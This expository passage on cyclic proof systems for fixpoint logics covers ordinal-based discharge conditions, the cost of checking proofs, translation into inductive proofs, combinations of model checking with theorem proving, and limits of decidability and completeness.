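The ordinal κ, which appeared when we unfolded nat(b), takes the place of an explicit ranking function in the proof. For example, the number 4 first enters nat at stage 5, and each move of the robot lowers the battery level's stage by one. However, we had to include the invariant b ≥ d in the goal from the start.

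The assumption nat(b) is also needed. The first-order facts of arithmetic also hold in structures that contain infinite numbers, where a robot at an infinite distance with an infinite charge could head home forever without arriving. No infinite number belongs to nat, because every member of nat enters at some stage and can be counted down to 0.

The property "never stranded", which we call Safe, has a cyclic proof of the same kind. Safe is a greatest fixpoint on the right of the sequent, so the ordinal comes from Safe itself. Starting from b ≥ d ≥ 0 ⊢ Safe^κ(d, b), we unfold once, check that the robot is not stranded, and follow an arbitrary step. This leaves κ′ < κ, b′ ≥ d′ ≥ 0 ⊢ Safe^κ′(d′, b′), which has the same form as the starting sequent. The ordinal decreases even if the robot charges and its battery level rises.

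### When a loop is sound

Sprenger and Dam define when such an arrow is allowed. A leaf N is a repeat of another sequent M, its companion, if some substitution σ turns every formula in M into a formula on the same side of N, and every ordinal inequality in M into one that holds at N. N may contain additional formulas, such as the inequality κ′ < κ in lines 7 and 8. A pre-proof is a finite derivation in which every leaf is an axiom or a repeat.

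The conclusion of a pre-proof can be invalid. For example, the formula μX.X holds in no state, because its construction starts from the empty set and never adds anything. But the right rule for μ reduces ⊢ μX.X to itself, which gives a pre-proof with two nodes.

To rule this out, Sprenger and Dam follow ordinals along paths through the graph. A trace picks an ordinal variable at each sequent on a path. From one sequent to the next, it may keep its variable or move to one that the current inequalities place below it. When the path follows an arrow back from N to M, the trace moves from σ(κ) at N to κ at M. The trace makes progress whenever it moves to a strictly smaller ordinal. Their discharge condition is:

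**Every infinite path has, from some point on, a trace that makes progress infinitely often.**

In the docking proof, the trace goes from κ to κ′ on the way down to line 7 or 8. The arrow then takes the trace from κ′ back to κ in line 2, where it starts again. This works in any order the path takes the two loops. The pre-proof of μX.X has no ordinals, so it has no traces and fails.

Suppose we try to prove the false claim that a docked robot eventually leaves the dock. We start from nat^κ(b), and the robot charges to a new level b′. Even if we assume nat(b′), unfolding it gives a fresh ordinal λ with no known relation to κ. The new goal is a repeat, with λ in place of κ, but the proof attempt fails because no trace can pass from κ to λ.

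### Soundness by infinite descent

The soundness proof uses Fermat's method of infinite descent. Suppose that a pre-proof meets the discharge condition, but its conclusion is false for some choice of values:

1. Each rule is sound, so if its conclusion is false, at least one of its premises is false too. The variables that the two sequents share keep their values, and fresh variables receive suitable new ones. We move to the false premise.
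2. If we arrive at a repeat N, its companion M is false as well, when each variable of M takes the value that σ gives it. In the docking proof, κ takes the value that κ′ had.
3. An axiom cannot be false, so we never have to stop, and we obtain an infinite path of false sequents.
4. By the discharge condition, this path has a trace that makes progress infinitely often. The values of the ordinals on the trace never rise, and they fall infinitely often.

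No sequence of ordinals can do this, so the conclusion is true.

Dam and Gurov present the same argument as a game for one player, the refuter, who walks through the graph and chooses values for the variables. The values must respect all the transition claims and ordinal inequalities assumed along the way, and the refuter wins if the walk never ends. A pre-proof is a proof if the refuter cannot win. Sprenger and Dam showed that this semantic condition is equivalent to the condition on traces. If some infinite path has no trace of the required kind, the refuter can assign ordinals along the whole path without violating an inequality, and therefore wins.

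A rejected pre-proof fails to establish its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, and another pre-proof of the same sequent may succeed.

Many other cyclic systems have no ordinal variables. Their traces follow individual formulas and count progress when a least fixpoint unfolds on the left. Enqvist (2025), in *Computation by infinite descent made explicit*, points out that this fits badly with the cut rule, because the record of what has decreased is tied to particular occurrences of formulas. Systems with explicit ordinals keep that record in inequalities between the ordinals. Enqvist's condition requires an infinite descending chain of ordinal variables on every infinite branch, and it accepts some sound proofs that the usual trace condition rejects. Another remedy lets a trace change direction and "bounce" between formulas at a cut, but that condition is undecidable, whereas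 Enqvist's is decidable.

### The cost of checking a proof

A pre-proof with loops can have infinitely many infinite paths, so a program cannot test them one at a time. Sprenger and Dam reduce the test to comparing two Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read an infinite sequence and accept it if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. Here the sequences list the repeats that a path uses, in order. The first automaton accepts the sequences that belong to actual paths through the graph. The second accepts those along which some trace could make progress infinitely often. The pre-proof is a proof exactly when the second automaton accepts every sequence that the first accepts.

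The second automaton has to check ordinals only at the repeats. Inequalities accumulate down the derivation tree and never disappear, so a trace can progress at the next repeat instead of earlier.

If m is the number of nodes plus the number of free ordinal variables in the conclusion, the test takes time 2^O(m² log m). The slowest step is complementing the second automaton. In 2003 Sprenger and Dam did not know whether a polynomial-time test existed. Curzi and Melgaard (2025), in *Cyclic proof theory of generalised inductive definitions*, describe checks of this kind as PSPACE-complete in general, which means they are among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

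A stricter test takes time at most proportional to m³. For every set of repeats that a single path can keep using forever, it requires one ordinal variable that at least one repeat in the set lowers and none raises or loses. The docking proof passes because both of its loops lower κ.

The stricter test rejects some pre-proofs that the condition on traces accepts. For example, let φ = μX(x).∃z.X(z), a predicate that holds of nothing, and consider the sequent φ(x), φ(y) ⊢, which says that φ(x) and φ(y) cannot both hold. Each assumption supplies an ordinal, and Sprenger and Dam give a pre-proof with a single loop that lowers one ordinal and then swaps the two. The condition on traces accepts the loop because each ordinal decreases on every second pass. The stricter test rejects it because neither ordinal variable keeps its place. A prover could avoid the problem here by not swapping the ordinals,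 and Sprenger and Dam were unsure how often the difference matters in practice.

### Interference between fixpoints

Two loops can each be sound and still be unsound together. Dam illustrates this with a pair of formulas written with diamonds. The steps are easier to check with boxes, on a machine where each state has exactly one transition, labelled a or b:

F = μX₁.νX₂.([a]X₂ ∧ [b]X₁)

G = μY₁.νY₂.([a]Y₁ ∧ [b]Y₂)

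In F, each b leads back to the outer least fixpoint, which allows only finitely many returns, and each a leads back to the inner greatest fixpoint. So F means that b happens only finitely often, and G means the same for a. The sequent ⊢ s : F, s : G means that every run has finitely many b's or finitely many a's, which is false for the run a, b, a, b, ….

Let F₂ and G₂ be the inner fixpoints. Both are greatest fixpoints on the right, so they receive fresh ordinals, and the goal becomes ⊢ s : F₂^α, s : G₂^β. We unfold both and look at the next state t:

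| Next action | Remaining goal | Ordinal for F₂ | Ordinal for G₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | ⊢ t : F₂^α′, t : G | falls from α to α′ | lost, since G starts again with a fresh β″ |
| b | ⊢ t : F, t : G₂^β′ | lost, since F starts again with a fresh α″ | falls from β to β′ |

Unfolding G in the first row and F in the second makes both goals repeats of ⊢ s : F₂^α, s : G₂^β. A prover that closes every loop that returns to a greatest fixpoint, or every loop that lowers some ordinal, would accept both and "prove" the false sequent.

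Each loop is acceptable on its own. If a happens forever, α keeps decreasing, and the run indeed contains no more b's. But a path that alternates between the loops loses β at every a and α at every b. No trace continues along the whole path, so the discharge condition rejects the pre-proof. Dam notes that constants and tags do not handle this case easily, because they record the history of one formula, and this fault comes from how two histories combine.

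Dam and Gurov give two formulas for which loops like these succeed in proving one implication but fail for its converse. The first formula, μX.νY.([a]X ∧ [b]Y), means that every sequence of a's and b's contains only finitely many a's. The second, νY.μX.([a]X ∧ [b]Y), means that every unbroken block of a's is finite. In the proof that the first implies the second, the assumption supplies an ordinal κ and the conclusion an ordinal λ. The loop for a lowers κ and preserves λ, while the loop for b lowers λ and preserves κ. The proof succeeds because a path that takes the a-loop infinitely often lowers κ infinitely often, and any other path eventually takes only the b-loop, which lowers λ each time. When the same method is tried on the converse, each loop lowers one ordinal but loses the other, as in Dam's example. The converse is false, since the run a, b, a, b, … has infinitely many a's in blocks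 of length one.

### Explicit induction

The usual alternative to a loop is an induction rule. To prove ψ(κ) for every ordinal κ, one proves ψ(κ) under the assumption that ψ(κ′) holds for every κ′ < κ. For the robot, ψ(κ) would be

∀d, b.((nat^κ(b) ∧ b ≥ d ≥ 0) → Dock(d, b))

A prover who uses this rule has to choose ψ before starting. In the cyclic proof, line 2 becomes an induction hypothesis only once lines 7 and 8 turn out to match it. Sprenger and Dam (2003), in *On the Structure of Inductive Reasoning*, argue that cyclic proofs make proof search easier by postponing the choice of an induction strategy as long as possible. They prove that the two styles are equally powerful in their first-order system by showing how to convert proofs in each style into the other.

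**From induction to a cycle.** Suppose we have proved the induction step and want a cyclic proof of ⊢ ψ(κ). We use cut with the lemma "ψ(κ′) for every κ′ < κ", from which the induction step gives ψ(κ). To prove the lemma, we take an arbitrary κ′ < κ, which leaves κ′ < κ ⊢ ψ(κ′). This sequent repeats ⊢ ψ(κ) with a smaller ordinal, so the proof is complete.

To turn a cyclic proof into a proof by induction, we insert the induction rule at each companion and use the entire sequent as the hypothesis, with its other variables universally quantified. The ordinal is smaller at the repeat, so the hypothesis applies there. If there are several loops, the inductions have to be nested in the right order.

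The Ackermann function is an example where the order matters:

- A(0, y) = y + 1
- A(x + 1, 0) = A(x, 1)
- A(x + 1, y + 1) = A(x, A(x + 1, y))

To prove that A always returns a value, we must use an outer induction on x and an inner one on y. The inner call in the last line lowers y and keeps x the same, but other calls lower x and may make y arbitrarily large. If the inductions were reversed, the hypothesis about y would not apply to calls that lower x but increase y.

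In a cyclic proof, the position of the loops in the tree may not match this order. Sprenger and Dam then unfold the graph, copying parts of it until the positions match. For n nodes and r repeats, the result has at most about 2^(n × r) nodes. They note that the conversion could let ordinary theorem provers work together with the cyclic prover for Erlang, provided the proofs do not become too large.

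### Where the two styles differ

Cyclic and inductive proof systems are not equivalent in every logic. Curzi and Melgaard report two results by Stefano Berardi and Makoto Tatsuta about first-order logic with inductively defined predicates such as nat. In general, the two systems do not prove the same theorems, but they do once the axioms of Peano arithmetic are added. A cycle can usually imitate an induction rule, so when the systems differ, the cyclic one proves more. Sprenger and Dam's conversion avoids this problem because their logic has quantifiers over ordinals, which let a single formula express a whole sequent as an induction hypothesis.

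Arithmetic can also supply what the induction hypotheses need. *Unravelling Cyclic First-Order Arithmetic* (Leigh and Wehr, 2025) adapts the unfolding method to Peano arithmetic and its constructive counterpart, Heyting arithmetic, and shows that the cyclic and inductive systems for each prove the same theorems. For Peano arithmetic, the method also recovers Anupam Das's earlier result that if the cycles use formulas with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all", the inductive proof may need n + 1 blocks. A cyclic proof can therefore use simpler formulas than an inductive proof of the same theorem.

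Curzi and Melgaard treat a stronger theory, Peano arithmetic with nested least and greatest fixpoints, which is close to the logic of the docking proof with variables that range over the natural numbers. They show that its cyclic and inductive versions prove the same statements of ordinary arithmetic. Their argument uses an intermediate system in which annotations on each sequent track progress, so a checker can judge loops more locally.

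This idea comes from *Cyclic proofs for the first-order μ-calculus* (Afshari, Enqvist and Leigh, 2024), which replaced the condition on traces with one on paths. Afshari and colleagues proved their system sound and as expressive as the trace-based systems. For the fragment that corresponds to the modal μ-calculus, they also proved it complete without the cut rule.

### A direct translation

*A Direct Translation from Abstract Cyclic Proofs to Inductive Proofs* (Grotenhuis and Otten, 2026) extends the unfolding method to a general class of cyclic systems. It describes each rule by a graph that shows, for each quantity in the conclusion, which quantities in a premise are no larger and which are strictly smaller. A cyclic derivation is a proof if every infinite branch contains a chain of these relations that is strict infinitely often. This definition covers both Sprenger and Dam's ordinals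 and recursive programs, where the calls act as the loops.

The translation has two stages. The first unfolds the proof into what Grotenhuis and Otten call a well-organized form, in which every loop lowers a quantity of its own and preserves the quantities that the loops around it depend on. The form also records which variables and inequalities are still relevant at each point. The second stage introduces an induction hypothesis at the start of each loop and applies it at the end. Forgetting irrelevant facts matters because the induction hypothesis has the current assumptions as conditions, and each must be proved again before the hypothesis can be used.

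Some facts must be kept, however. Suppose a loop starts with two quantities y and z, both below an earlier quantity x, and neither y nor z falls on every round. Leigh and Wehr handle such cases by induction on the larger of the two, which works for natural numbers. In other well-founded orders, two elements may be incomparable, so that neither is the larger. For example, if one list counts as smaller than another when it is a proper tail of it, the lists (1) and (2) are incomparable. Grotenhuis and Otten instead keep the inequalities y < x and z < x in the sequent and do induction on x, with a hypothesis about every smaller x′ and all y′ and z′ below x′.

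They also report that Dominik Wehr proved a general unfolding theorem in his doctoral thesis. If a finite automaton can express a cyclic system's soundness condition, every proof in that system unfolds into one whose loops have an induction order, in which each loop lowers its own ordinal and preserves those of the loops above it. In 2003, Sprenger and Dam left open whether their stricter m³ test can prove fewer sequents than the full condition on traces, but they guessed that it does not. Wehr's theorem supports their guess, because for proofs whose loops all return to an ancestor in the tree, passing the m³ test is equivalent to having an induction order. The unfolded proof may, however, be much larger than the original.

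## Combining model checking with deduction

A cyclic proof already mixes the two methods. Following transitions until a goal repeats is model checking, while proving a lemma about an unknown state and then using it is deduction. Researchers have combined the methods in three main ways, which differ in what a person has to supply:

| Combination | What a person supplies | What programs do |
| --- | --- | --- |
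| One calculus for both | lemmas about the parts of the system | follow transitions and check that the loops are sound |
| Finite abstraction | the facts about the data that the model should track | build a finite model with a theorem prover and explore it with a model checker |
| Model checking as proof search | only the system and the formula, if finitely many states are reachable | find the whole proof |

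### A process that grows

Dam uses a very small process to show why exploration alone is not enough:

P = up.(down | P)

The bar puts two processes side by side, and each can move without the other. Here "down" is short for a process that performs one "down" and becomes 0, the process that does nothing. One can think of P as a dock that sends out a new robot with each "up", where each robot later returns with a "down". The claim to prove is that a "down" is possible after every "up":

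F = νX.([up]⟨down⟩true ∧ [up]X ∧ [down]X)

A model checker would go from P to down | P, then to down | (down | P), and so on. Each "up" adds another component, so this sequence never returns to an earlier state, and no tag closes the branch. But each of these states has the form down | x, where x is the state before it. This suggests the lemma "if x satisfies F, then down | x satisfies F". The proof then goes as follows:

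1. The goal is ⊢ P : F. The only action of P is "up", which leads to down | P. A "down" is possible there, so it remains to prove ⊢ down | P : F.
2. The prover now makes a cut. It puts an unknown process x in place of P, which splits the goal into ⊢ P : F and the lemma x : F ⊢ down | x : F.
3. The sequent ⊢ P : F repeats the goal, so this branch returns to step 1.
4. To prove the lemma, the prover considers each move of down | x. Suppose x moves to y. Then the whole process moves to down | y, where the left-hand "down" is still possible. Since x satisfies F, so does y, and the remaining sequent, y : F ⊢ down | y : F, repeats the lemma.
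5. The left-hand component can also perform its "down", which leads to 0 | x. This leaves x : F ⊢ 0 | x : F. Because 0 never moves, 0 | x can do exactly what x can do, and a second induction of the same kind proves the sequent.

The loops are sound only if the proof works with stages of F. Step 1 lowers the stage from κ to κ′, and the cut must use F^κ′ instead of plain F so that step 3 returns to the goal with a smaller ordinal.

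Only step 2 takes any insight, and here the lemma was easy to guess because the same property holds of the part and the whole. Dam and Gurov (2000), in *Compositional Verification of CCS Processes*, call this a convenient case and attribute it partly to the lack of communication between the components. Their own example is a liveness property of a similar process:

Counter = up.(Counter | down.Counter)

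Here each "down" releases a new Counter. They prove that no run ends in an endless series of "down" actions. Let φ be μX.νY.(⟨up⟩X ∨ ⟨down⟩Y), which means that some run does end that way. The main lemma is

x | y : φ ⊢ x : φ, y : φ

If x | y has such a run, at least one of x and y performs "down" infinitely often and has such a run by itself. We cannot know in advance which one, so the sequent needs two formulas on the right.

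### Turning a language's rules into proof rules

Step 4 relied on knowing every move that down | x can make. Simpson's system gets such facts from the definition of the language. Each construct has rules for proving that a transition exists and rules for using the assumption that one exists. For a prefix a.p and a parallel composition p | q without communication, they are:

- **Proving a transition.** The transition a.p –a→ p needs no proof. To prove p | q –a→ p′ | q, one proves p –a→ p′, and the rule for q is similar.
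- **Using a transition of a.p.** If a.p –a→ x, then x is p. The assumption a.p –b→ x, with b different from a, is contradictory, so the goal is proved.
- **Using a transition of p | q.** If p | q –a→ x, there are two cases. Either p –a→ y and x is y | q, or q –a→ z and x is p | z.

The rules for proving transitions are the language's own transition rules. The rules for using transitions express that the language has no others, and every proof of a box formula needs this fact. Full CCS adds a case in which p and q communicate. According to Dam and Gurov, the method works for any language whose transition rules have a standard form called GSOS. To verify programs in another language, one replaces the rules for transitions and keeps the rules for the logic.

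Further rules then follow for proving a property of a parallel system from properties of its components. To prove p | q : [a]F, a person chooses two formulas F₁ and F₂ and proves

- ⊢ p : [a]F₁
- ⊢ q : [a]F₂
- x : F₁ ⊢ x | q : F
- y : F₂ ⊢ p | y : F

The first two goals each concern one component. In the third, q runs in parallel with an unknown process, and we know only that this process satisfies F₁. A proof of the third goal therefore stays valid if we replace p with any other component that satisfies [a]F₁.

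Dam and Gurov note that, for systems with finitely many states, their calculus reduces to an ordinary model checker and can prove every true claim. A person has to supply lemmas only when the proof search would otherwise not end.

### The Erlang Verification Tool

The group at SICS built these ideas into the Erlang Verification Tool, mostly between 1996 and 2001. An Erlang process has an identifier, a mailbox for incoming messages and an expression it is evaluating. It can also create new processes, so a running system may grow as P does. The tool is an interactive theorem prover, but it keeps the whole proof graph instead of only the open goals, because it has to find and check loops.

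One of Dam's examples is a server that receives requests to apply a function to some arguments. For each request it creates a new process, which computes the result and sends it to the client, while the server goes back to waiting. The specification says that if the computation terminates and sends no messages of its own, then a reply to the client eventually becomes possible. After one request the system consists of a reply process and the server, and two cuts separate them:

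- The reply process eventually sends its message, and it sends messages only to the client.
- The server sends nothing and accepts only messages addressed to itself.
- Any two processes with these properties, running side by side, eventually send the reply.

The third claim contains no program code. It replaces both programs with unknown processes, much as the lemma about down | x replaced P.

The group and its partners applied the tool to part of a distributed database lookup manager, a billing agent and a generic server. In 2004 Dam called it a proof of concept that "actually works", but said that it had taken a lot of work to build and was not for beginners. The main difficulty, as in the small robot example, was "finding the right invariant". Dam added, with a smiley, that more resources would have produced a really useful tool.

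### Building a finite model with a theorem prover

In *Combining Theorem Proving and Model Checking through Symbolic Analysis*, Shankar (2000) uses a theorem prover to build a finite abstraction of the system and a model checker to explore it, so that a person does not have to guess the exact invariant. He divides the work this way because theorem provers are good at working out how a single transition affects a given fact, but bad at following the consequences around a loop. Earlier combinations called a model checker from inside a theorem prover to settle finite subgoals, but they had limited success because such subgoals rarely come up in proofs about infinite systems.

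Shankar's first example is a two-process version of Lamport's bakery algorithm. Processes P and Q take numbered tickets, x and y, and must never be in their critical sections at the same time. Both start asleep, with x = y = 0. P behaves as follows:

| P is | It can move if | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sleeping | always | x becomes y + 1, and P is trying |
| trying | y = 0 or x < y | P is critical |
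| critical | always | x becomes 0, and P is sleeping |

Q does the same with the tickets swapped, except that it may also enter when the tickets are equal. The tickets can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states. But the program only tests whether x = 0, y = 0 and x < y. The abstraction keeps these three truth values and the two processes' positions, which gives at most 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 states. When P takes a ticket, for example, x < y becomes false, because x is now y + 1. Model checking shows that the abstraction never has both processes in the critical section. The theorem prover PVS has a command that performs both the abstraction and the check.

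An abstraction has to meet three proof obligations. Let α map each state of the system to its abstract state, and let primes mark the abstract versions of the start condition, the transitions and the property:

- Init(s) ⊢ Init′(α(s)). Every start state maps to an abstract start state.
- Step(s, t) ⊢ Step′(α(s), α(t)). Every transition has an abstract counterpart.
- Safe′(α(s)) ⊢ Safe(s). The abstract property implies the real one.

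Every run of the system then corresponds to a run of the abstraction, so if no abstract run reaches a bad state, no real run does either. A program can construct the abstraction by trying to prove, for each possible abstract transition, that no real transition corresponds to it. It keeps the abstract transition if the prover fails, so a weak prover makes the abstraction less precise but never unsound.

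The abstraction may have runs that the system lacks, so something that can happen in the abstraction may be impossible in the system. Uribe's *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving* therefore restricts the basic result to universal properties, those that must hold on every run. Proving that something can happen also requires an abstraction that leaves out transitions the system might not have. Saïdi and Shankar used both kinds of approximation to cover the whole relational μ-calculus.

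Extra runs can also cause false alarms. Suppose the abstraction of our robot tracks only whether d = 0 and whether b ≥ 1. State (2, 1) then looks the same as (1, 1), so the model checker finds a path from the start to a stranded state that the real robot cannot follow. Tracking b ≥ d as well removes the false alarm, but b ≥ d is the invariant itself, so here abstraction doesn't save us the work of finding it. Abstraction helps more when the invariant is a complicated combination of simple facts, as in the bakery algorithm. With n facts there are 2^(2^n) such combinations, or 256 for n = 3. Building the abstraction takes only on the order of 2^n proof obligations, and the model checker then finds the right combination.

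A false alarm from the model checker can show which fact is missing. Shankar worked through an example by hand for the bakery algorithm with N processes, singling out one process a and merging all the others into a single abstract process. The model checker reported a run in which a came to hold the lowest ticket while another process was still critical. But the abstraction had already established that a holds the lowest ticket whenever it is critical, and since a could be any process, this is true of every process. Two processes cannot both hold the lowest ticket, because process numbers break ties, so the reported run is impossible. However, Uribe points out that, in general, the cycle of checking and refining may never end.

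### A prover that needs no lemmas

If finitely many states are reachable, a program can find the whole proof automatically. *SCTL* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes SCTLProV, a theorem prover for an extension of CTL. Its rules resemble Schuppe and Gurov's tag rules, and its sequents never contain assumptions, so nobody has to invent lemmas. The prover can output a proof of the formula as a certificate when the formula is true, and a proof of its negation when it is false. The extension of CTL lets formulas relate two states, for example to require that a planetary rover always eventually gets more than a given distance away from wherever it is now. This formula has to refer to an earlier position, just as the battery formula had to refer to an earlier charge.

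Jiang and colleagues compared SCTLProV with NuSMV, a model checker that represents whole sets of states by compact diagrams; Verds, which checks runs of bounded length; and iProver Modulo, a general theorem prover. The table gives the percentage of test cases that each tool solved within 20 minutes. Each of the first three rows covers 2,880 cases.

| Test programs | SCTLProV | NuSMV | Verds | iProver Modulo |
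| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 12 to 36 variables | 99.4 | 100 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Random, 24 to 72 variables | 90.2 | 25.3 | 65.1 | 55.6 |
| Random, 252 to 1,008 variables | 64.0 | 0 | 12.2 | 39.8 |
| Mutual exclusion and ring algorithms | 80.5 | 27.1 | 58.0 | not tested |

SCTLProV generates states only when the proof requires them, so it can handle a large system if a short proof exists. It verified mutual exclusion for 51 processes in 1.4 seconds, while NuSMV got no further than 12 processes. SCTLProV is fast partly because each goal carries instructions for what to do next if it succeeds or fails, so the program does not have to keep a long stack of unfinished calls. In a version without this technique, the share of random cases solved was 6 to 11 percentage points lower.

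NuSMV usually did better on properties that require searching nearly all states, such as many claims that something always holds. Safety claims typically have this form, so SCTLProV probably has a smaller advantage on them than in the overall percentages.

SCTLProV proved one substantial safety claim, about a concept for managing small aircraft around an airport. The model divides the airspace into 15 zones, each with a list of aircraft, and 24 rules describe how aircraft enter, move and leave. The model does not limit the length of the lists in advance, but only 54,221 states are reachable. SCTLProV checked eight properties in all of them in less than 30 seconds, including that no more than four aircraft are landing at once and that no zone holds too many. This example is difficult for conventional model checkers because its states contain lists and its rules are recursive algorithms. SCTLProV's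 input language allows both. The proof covers the traffic procedures but not the physical motion of the aircraft within a zone, and it depends on the number of reachable states being finite.

### Model checking in linear logic

In *A proof theory for model checking*, Heath and Miller (2018) explain model checking in general as a search for proofs. They use linear logic, in which a proof normally has to use each assumption exactly once, and add quantifiers, equality and fixpoints to it.

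To prove that every member of {0, 1} is in {0, 1, 2}, we need to check only two cases if we may assume that x is in {0, 1}, but the proof is infinite if "for all x" means checking every natural number. Heath and Miller combine small steps of this kind into larger rules with two phases, one that mechanically lists all the cases and one that makes choices. In a board game, the first phase lists the opponent's moves and the second picks a reply, much like Adam's and Eve's moves in the model-checking game.

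They also show that a model checker has to provide an invariant when its search loops. Suppose a graph has nodes a, b, c and d, with edges from a to b, b to c, and c to b. To prove that no path leads from b to d, we have to prove the same about c, which leads back to the claim about b. Their induction rule can use the set of all pairs of nodes except (b, d) and (c, d) as the invariant, because this set contains every pair joined by a path but not (b, d). A model checker that has computed the nodes reachable from b, namely b and c, can construct this invariant without help. Sprenger and Dam's cyclic rules would accept the loop directly, because "there is a path" is a least fixpoint on the left of the sequent and each unfolding lowers its ordinal.

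Many model checkers keep a table of goals they have already proved, to avoid proving them again. Heath and Miller turn such a table into a chain of cuts, where each entry is a lemma that later entries may use. A theorem prover can then add its own lemmas. In noughts and crosses, for example, it could prove that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who can win, which would let the model checker skip most positions. The two methods can also divide the proof that the nth Fibonacci number equals n² only for n = 0, 1 and 12. A model checker can test every n up to 12, and a proof by induction can show that the nth Fibonacci number is larger than n² for every larger n.

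Combining model checking with deduction depends on the model checker producing evidence that a deductive proof can use. Heath and Miller caution that even when a clever algorithm has established a property, it may be hard to extract an invariant from its results.

### Two systems from 2026

Most of these methods require describing the system as transitions and then reasoning about its states. Zhang (2026) instead gives a calculus for process logic, where [α]φ means that every run of the program α satisfies the linear-time property φ. Running one program after another is difficult to handle because temporal operators divide between the two programs in different ways. For example, if α; β must eventually reach a goal, it may do so during α or during β. Zhang labels each formula with a record of the run so far, so the proof can unfold the program first and examine the temporal property afterwards.

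Loops in the program lead to cyclic proofs, with a progress condition like the one in the previous section. Zhang proves that the calculus is complete if one may use all true statements of arithmetic as axioms. Earlier complete calculi for programs with data either lacked some LTL operators or covered only deterministic programs. The labels also reduce what the prover has to invent. The propositional version needs five temporal rules, while the older system has fifteen axioms that often require intermediate formulas. However, Zhang's programs have no parallel composition, so the calculus cannot describe Dam's growing process directly.

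Enríquez Mendoza, Speight and Rahli (2026), in *TPTL-DIST*, deal with processes that exchange messages under deadlines. A user describes the system by assumptions instead of listing its transitions. In their introductory example there are two:

- Every message arrives within time T.
- Whoever receives a message immediately forwards it to all the others.

If agent i sends a message to j, then j receives it within T and forwards it at once, so every agent has it within 2T. The proof quantifies over agents, so it holds for any number of them, whereas a model checker would need a fixed number. The deadline also makes the claim easier to handle than an ordinary liveness property, because a finite run refutes it if 2T passes before every agent has the message.

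The calculus uses a rule for induction over time instead of fixpoints. Enríquez Mendoza and colleagues formalised the calculus in Agda, a programming language whose type checker also checks proofs. They added an automatic proof search, and Agda checks the proofs it finds. Their main application is Pistis, a protocol for broadcasting messages on time even if some agents behave arbitrarily, and they proved its timeliness property in Agda. The forwarding example makes stronger assumptions, including that every agent is correct, and a single message that takes longer than T is enough to invalidate its conclusion.

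## Limits of decidability and completeness

The proof rules described so far are sound, so whatever they prove is true. How many of the true claims they can prove depends on what one asks for:

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Can a program decide whether a given system satisfies a formula? | Yes with finitely many states, but not in general with unbounded data |
| Can a proof system derive every valid formula, meaning every formula that holds in all systems? | Yes for the propositional μ-calculus, no for the first-order one |
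| Can a proof system derive every true claim about a given system if all true facts about the data count as axioms? | Often, but someone still has to establish those facts |

### Two counters make model checking undecidable

Imagine a robot on a floor with walls along two sides and no limit in the other two directions. Its position is a pair (x, y) of natural numbers, the distances from the two walls. It follows a finite list of numbered instructions of three kinds:

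- Add 1 to x (or y) and go to instruction j.
- If x (or y) is 0, go to instruction j. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to instruction k.
- Halt. This is instruction 0.

The robot can thus move one square at a time and detect a wall when it touches one. Computer scientists call this a two-counter machine, and Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can simulate any computer program. They do this by storing several numbers in one counter, for example a, b and c as x = 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. To add 1 to a, the machine doubles x by repeatedly subtracting 1 from x and adding 2 to y until x is 0, then moving the total back to x. To test whether b is 0, it checks whether x is divisible by 3.

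A state is a triple (i, x, y), where i is the current instruction. The transition relation Step has one or two cases for each instruction. If instruction 3 is "if x = 0, go to 0, otherwise subtract 1 and go to 5", its cases are:

- i = 3 ∧ x = 0 ∧ i′ = 0 ∧ x′ = x ∧ y′ = y
- i = 3 ∧ x ≥ 1 ∧ i′ = 5 ∧ x′ = x − 1 ∧ y′ = y

Started at instruction 1 with both counters at 0, the machine halts exactly if this formula is true:

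(μX(i, x, y).(i = 0 ∨ ∃i′, x′, y′.(Step(i, x, y, i′, x′, y′) ∧ X(i′, x′, y′))))(1, 0, 0)

This is an ordinary reachability formula with a single fixpoint. The halting problem is undecidable, so no program can decide this formula for every two-counter machine. Its negation, the safety claim "the machine never reaches instruction 0", is therefore undecidable too.

Running a machine will show that it halts if it does, but only a proof can show that it never halts. Suppose a sound proof system, whose proofs a program can check, proved every true claim of the form "this machine never halts". We could then run the machine while generating all proofs, and eventually either the machine would stop or a proof that it never halts would appear. This would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable, so every such proof system misses some true safety claims. Schöpp and Simpson (2002), in *Verifying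 Temporal Properties using Explicit Approximants*, make the general point that a proof system can be complete only for classes of systems whose model-checking problem is decidable, because a program could search for proofs of φ and "not φ" at the same time.

### Why the first-order logic has no complete proof system

Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that first-order logic without fixpoints has a proof system that derives every valid formula. Adding μ rules out such a proof system, because the least fixpoint nat excludes the infinite numbers that the first-order laws of arithmetic allow.

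Let Q be the conjunction of six laws, which Leigh and Wehr use as axioms alongside induction:

- 0 ≠ n + 1
- if m + 1 = n + 1, then m = n
- m + 0 = m
- m + (n + 1) = (m + n) + 1
- m · 0 = 0
- m · (n + 1) = m · n + m

For any sentence A of arithmetic, consider the formula

(Q ∧ ∀n.nat(n)) → A

If the left side holds in a structure, its objects are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the usual addition and multiplication. The whole formula is therefore valid exactly when A is true of the natural numbers. No proof system can derive all valid formulas and no others, because a program could then list every true sentence of arithmetic by generating proofs, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

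The theorem also applies to cyclic proofs, since a program can check them too. For any consistent proof system that includes basic arithmetic, we can construct a true safety claim that the system cannot prove. We build a two-counter machine that generates the system's proofs and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. The machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove this.

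### Kozen's axioms and Walukiewicz's theorem

The propositional μ-calculus cannot single out the natural numbers in this way, because every formula that holds in some state of some system also holds in a finite system. Kozen took a standard proof system for modal logic and added one axiom and one rule:

- **Axiom:** α(μX.α(X)) → μX.α(X)
- **Rule:** from α(β) → β, infer μX.α(X) → β

They express the Knaster–Tarski formula for a least fixpoint. The axiom says that the fixpoint satisfies F(S) ⊆ S, and the rule says that it lies inside every set that does. For example, let R be μX.(p ∨ q ∨ ⟨−⟩X), which means that p or q can be reached. We can prove that R holds wherever p can be reached:

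1. (p ∨ q ∨ ⟨−⟩R) → R is an instance of the axiom.
2. (p ∨ ⟨−⟩R) → R follows, because its left side is stronger.
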